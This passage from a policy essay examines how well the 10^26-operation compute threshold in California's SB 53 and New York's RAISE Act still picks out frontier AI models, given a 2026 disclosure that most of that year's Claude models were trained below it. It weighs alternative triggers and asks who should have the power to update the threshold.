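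*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why lawmakers liked this measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Researchers had found that its errors fall predictably as developers add data and computation, so regulators could roughly estimate a model's capabilities before it was built. Large runs also need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which officials can track. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, so the rules wouldn't affect anyone else.

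The choice of 10^26 was more provisional. Caputo notes that the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace the triggers in Biden's order with new ones. Trump revoked the order before that happened, so the states copied a number meant as a stopgap.

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan warned that compute thresholds and other regulatory triggers based on a model's characteristics could quickly go out of date, and that giving a regulator power to update them might not be enough. They proposed instead regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, much as governments already regulate financial firms and insurers.

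Caputo predicted more specifically in January 2025 that the new laws would stop working just as the risks grew if progress came mainly from models computing for longer while they answered. Training thresholds don't include that computation, as Leicht also noted. New "reasoning" models were improving this way, while several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text.

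Caputo was only partly right about the technology. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The article shows that pretraining is still improving at both Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 53 also addresses part of Caputo's objection, because it counts the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. But Kaplan's article revealed a different weakness in the threshold.

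### What the 2026 Claude models mean for coverage

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

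That clarification matters because of how SB 53 counts. According to the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer therefore has to add everything up. Four invented models show the effect:

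| Model | Original run | Later training | Total | Over 10^26 (California, New York) | Over 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model built with older methods | 15 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 16 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| More capable model built efficiently | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| The same efficient model after an update | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 11 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
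| Small model distilled from the large one | 0.6 × 10^25 | 0.2 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 | No | No |

The efficient model is the most dangerous of the four at release, but neither state law treats it as a frontier model at that point. A later update takes it over the computation threshold, even if the update hardly improves the model. Counting later training stops a developer from avoiding the law by splitting one large run into stages, but it doesn't help when the whole process uses less computation.

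A distilled model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so it may have abilities that took far more computation to produce than its own training used. SB 53 is unclear on whether to count the computation used to train the larger model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models, but New York dropped that provision in favour of California's wording.

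Anthropic almost certainly remains covered. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one frontier model. Vladimir_Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied to backslashN that Kaplan's wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable being above the threshold. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million, so it still has to publish a framework.

But SB 53 requires the framework to cover only the company's frontier models, and its duties to publish model reports and report safety incidents are limited in the same way. Anthropic therefore seems to have had no such duties for most of the Claude models released in 2026. It can still apply its framework to those models, but then California is relying on the kind of voluntary practice that SB 53 was supposed to make compulsory. A developer that kept every model below the threshold would escape the law entirely,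 however high its revenue.

This objection is stronger than the ones people could make when Newsom signed the law. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of SB 53 (October 2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. It also warned that more efficient training could bring riskier models below the threshold. A year later, some of Anthropic's best models were below it too.

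The EU's lower threshold looks better on this evidence. Critics had asked the Commission to update it because so many models were about to pass it. If the Commission had adopted the American figure, most of the 2026 Claude models would now fall below the threshold. Leaving an update power unused is therefore not always a loss, even when the benefit is unplanned.

### Errors in both directions

No single threshold for training operations can account for both better training methods and cheaper chips. Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper chips let more companies reach any given number of operations, which is a reason to raise it.

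Nesov guesses that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods available later in 2026 cut the requirement by a factor of about three. A developer could then build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, which is the legal threshold. If the same gain came every year, the requirement would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. Legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering models of that ability.

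They would meet opposition long before that. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10^25. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His worry is reasonable, because a run of that size will keep getting cheaper. Kaplan's disclosure does not refute it, but it shows that the higher American figure no longer reliably identifies the "true frontier companies" that Sacks wants the rules to single out.

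SB 53 makes the choice harder because it has two aims. The Department of Technology must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier", which is a relative standard, but the law is meant to prevent catastrophes. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models have overtaken it. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

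### Why the number is hard to replace

Some provisions are hard to change partly because others depend on them. In SB 53, the definition of a frontier model determines who is a frontier developer, and therefore who can be a large frontier developer. If legislators lowered the compute threshold in that definition to cover efficient models, they would also change who must publish a framework, who must report incidents and whom the Attorney General can sue. By contrast, they could cut the maximum fine without changing any other provision.

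Definitions also become harder to change when states copy them from one another. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that five or ten different state definitions would be hard to comply with, and suggests that states keep theirs aligned. California's Department of Technology must recommend following a federal definition if one exists and suits the purposes of the law. Both policies are sensible, but they give a state a reason to keep an outdated number until others change theirs. Copying is probably not a decisive obstacle, though, since New York matched California's revenue test in a single amendment and could presumably match a new training trigger just as quickly.

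The lack of an agreed substitute is a bigger obstacle. There are at least four candidates:

- **Cost.** A Michigan bill skips computation and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. This would probably catch a rich developer's efficient models. But as training gets cheaper, a cost test has the same weakness as a compute test.
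- **The size of the company.** Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover everything a large developer builds, so the efficiency of a particular model would not matter. It would miss dangerous models from small companies. The technology trade group CCIA argues that small developers can build models about as capable and risky as those of large ones.
- **Dangerous abilities.** This comes closest to what the law is trying to control, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and developers have already had trouble interpreting their own tests.
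- **Pretraining loss.** Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan called the proposal valuable but listed several drawbacks to using loss as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, for example, which now contributes a great deal to what models can do.

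SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when choosing among such options, to consider whether a developer can know before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Computation does well on the first two criteria, which helps explain why it has survived, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic trained its early Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered the figure substantially after Kaplan's statement. Outsiders who follow this closely had been wrong about whether those models were above the legal threshold.

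LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, agreed with the draft of California's 2025 expert report that compute thresholds, combined with other tests, were better for now than thresholds based on the developer. But it also wrote that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete", so a law should make its definitions quick and easy to update.

In California, by contrast, only the legislature can update SB 53's definitions, which are the layer that experts most expected to go out of date. California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the new board's approval. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over definitions. By September 2025, legislators had replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to a California State Assembly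 analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the same change.

Elected representatives may reasonably want to keep the power to move the threshold, because moving it changes which companies can face million-dollar penalties. But if the legislature keeps that power, it has to act in time when the threshold needs to change.

The first recommendations may be out of date when they arrive. The Department of Technology said it would review only public comments submitted through its form before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. Its report is due by 1 January 2027. The statute requires it to assess recent evidence, so it can consider the disclosure, but it has less than a month to do so. If it leaves the disclosure out, the next scheduled report is a year away.

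California could adopt a feasible improvement that EU law already contains. It could keep 10^26 as the automatic trigger and let an agency add individual models from large developers when they are as capable as models above that threshold. The agency would need technical staff, and developers would need a way to appeal, but the largest companies already test and document these models, so the extra cost to them should be small. This change seems likely to pass the remediability test, although nobody has estimated the costs.

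California's 10^26 threshold cannot fairly be called locked in yet, because the best evidence against it is only days old. The state will have received two sets of recommendations by the start of 2028. If it still relies on that threshold alone when the 2028 legislative session ends, and developers are still building leading models below it, it will be accurate to call the threshold locked in.

### A lasting duty with changeable contents

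It is much less worrying if the outermost layer persists. Many people would call it good design to fix a general duty in law and leave the details to documents that can change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues similarly describe SB 53 as a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gathers evidence that legislators can use later.

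Ball's example of a model that keeps learning after release shows the strength of a general duty to manage severe risks. Under such a duty, a developer can add continuous testing to its framework without a change to the statute.

The compute threshold is much harder to apply to the same example. If a model changes its own weights while it works, some of its ordinary operation is also training. Its training compute could pass 10^26 operations months after release, without anyone deciding to start a new training run. SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies", and a court would have to decide whether that includes what a model learns on a customer's building site. The general duty would survive this change in technology, but companies could no longer be sure when it applied to them.

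The statutory duty is only as good as the threshold that triggers it. Under SB 53, developers can rewrite their frameworks in weeks, but only the legislature can change the threshold that determines whether the duty applies. It would be better to set the duty in statute and let a public body adjust the threshold, as SB 1047 proposed. LawAI gives similar advice.

The other weakness is that the developer controls the part that can be changed. Under SB 53, the state can punish a developer for breaking its framework or hiding what it does, but cannot demand a better framework.

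The view that companies should not set their own safety standards now has official support. In November 2026 the California governor's office recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent experts would check compliance throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order a model shut down in an emergency or limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Some developers also want government to have more power than current laws give it. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous releases (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

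The Californian proposal would change two layers that every American law so far has left unchanged. Baseline standards for all companies would make the 10^26 figure less important. The state would also set the minimum that a framework had to contain, though developers would probably still write their own. The proposal is still only a set of recommendations, and the legislature has not voted on any of them.
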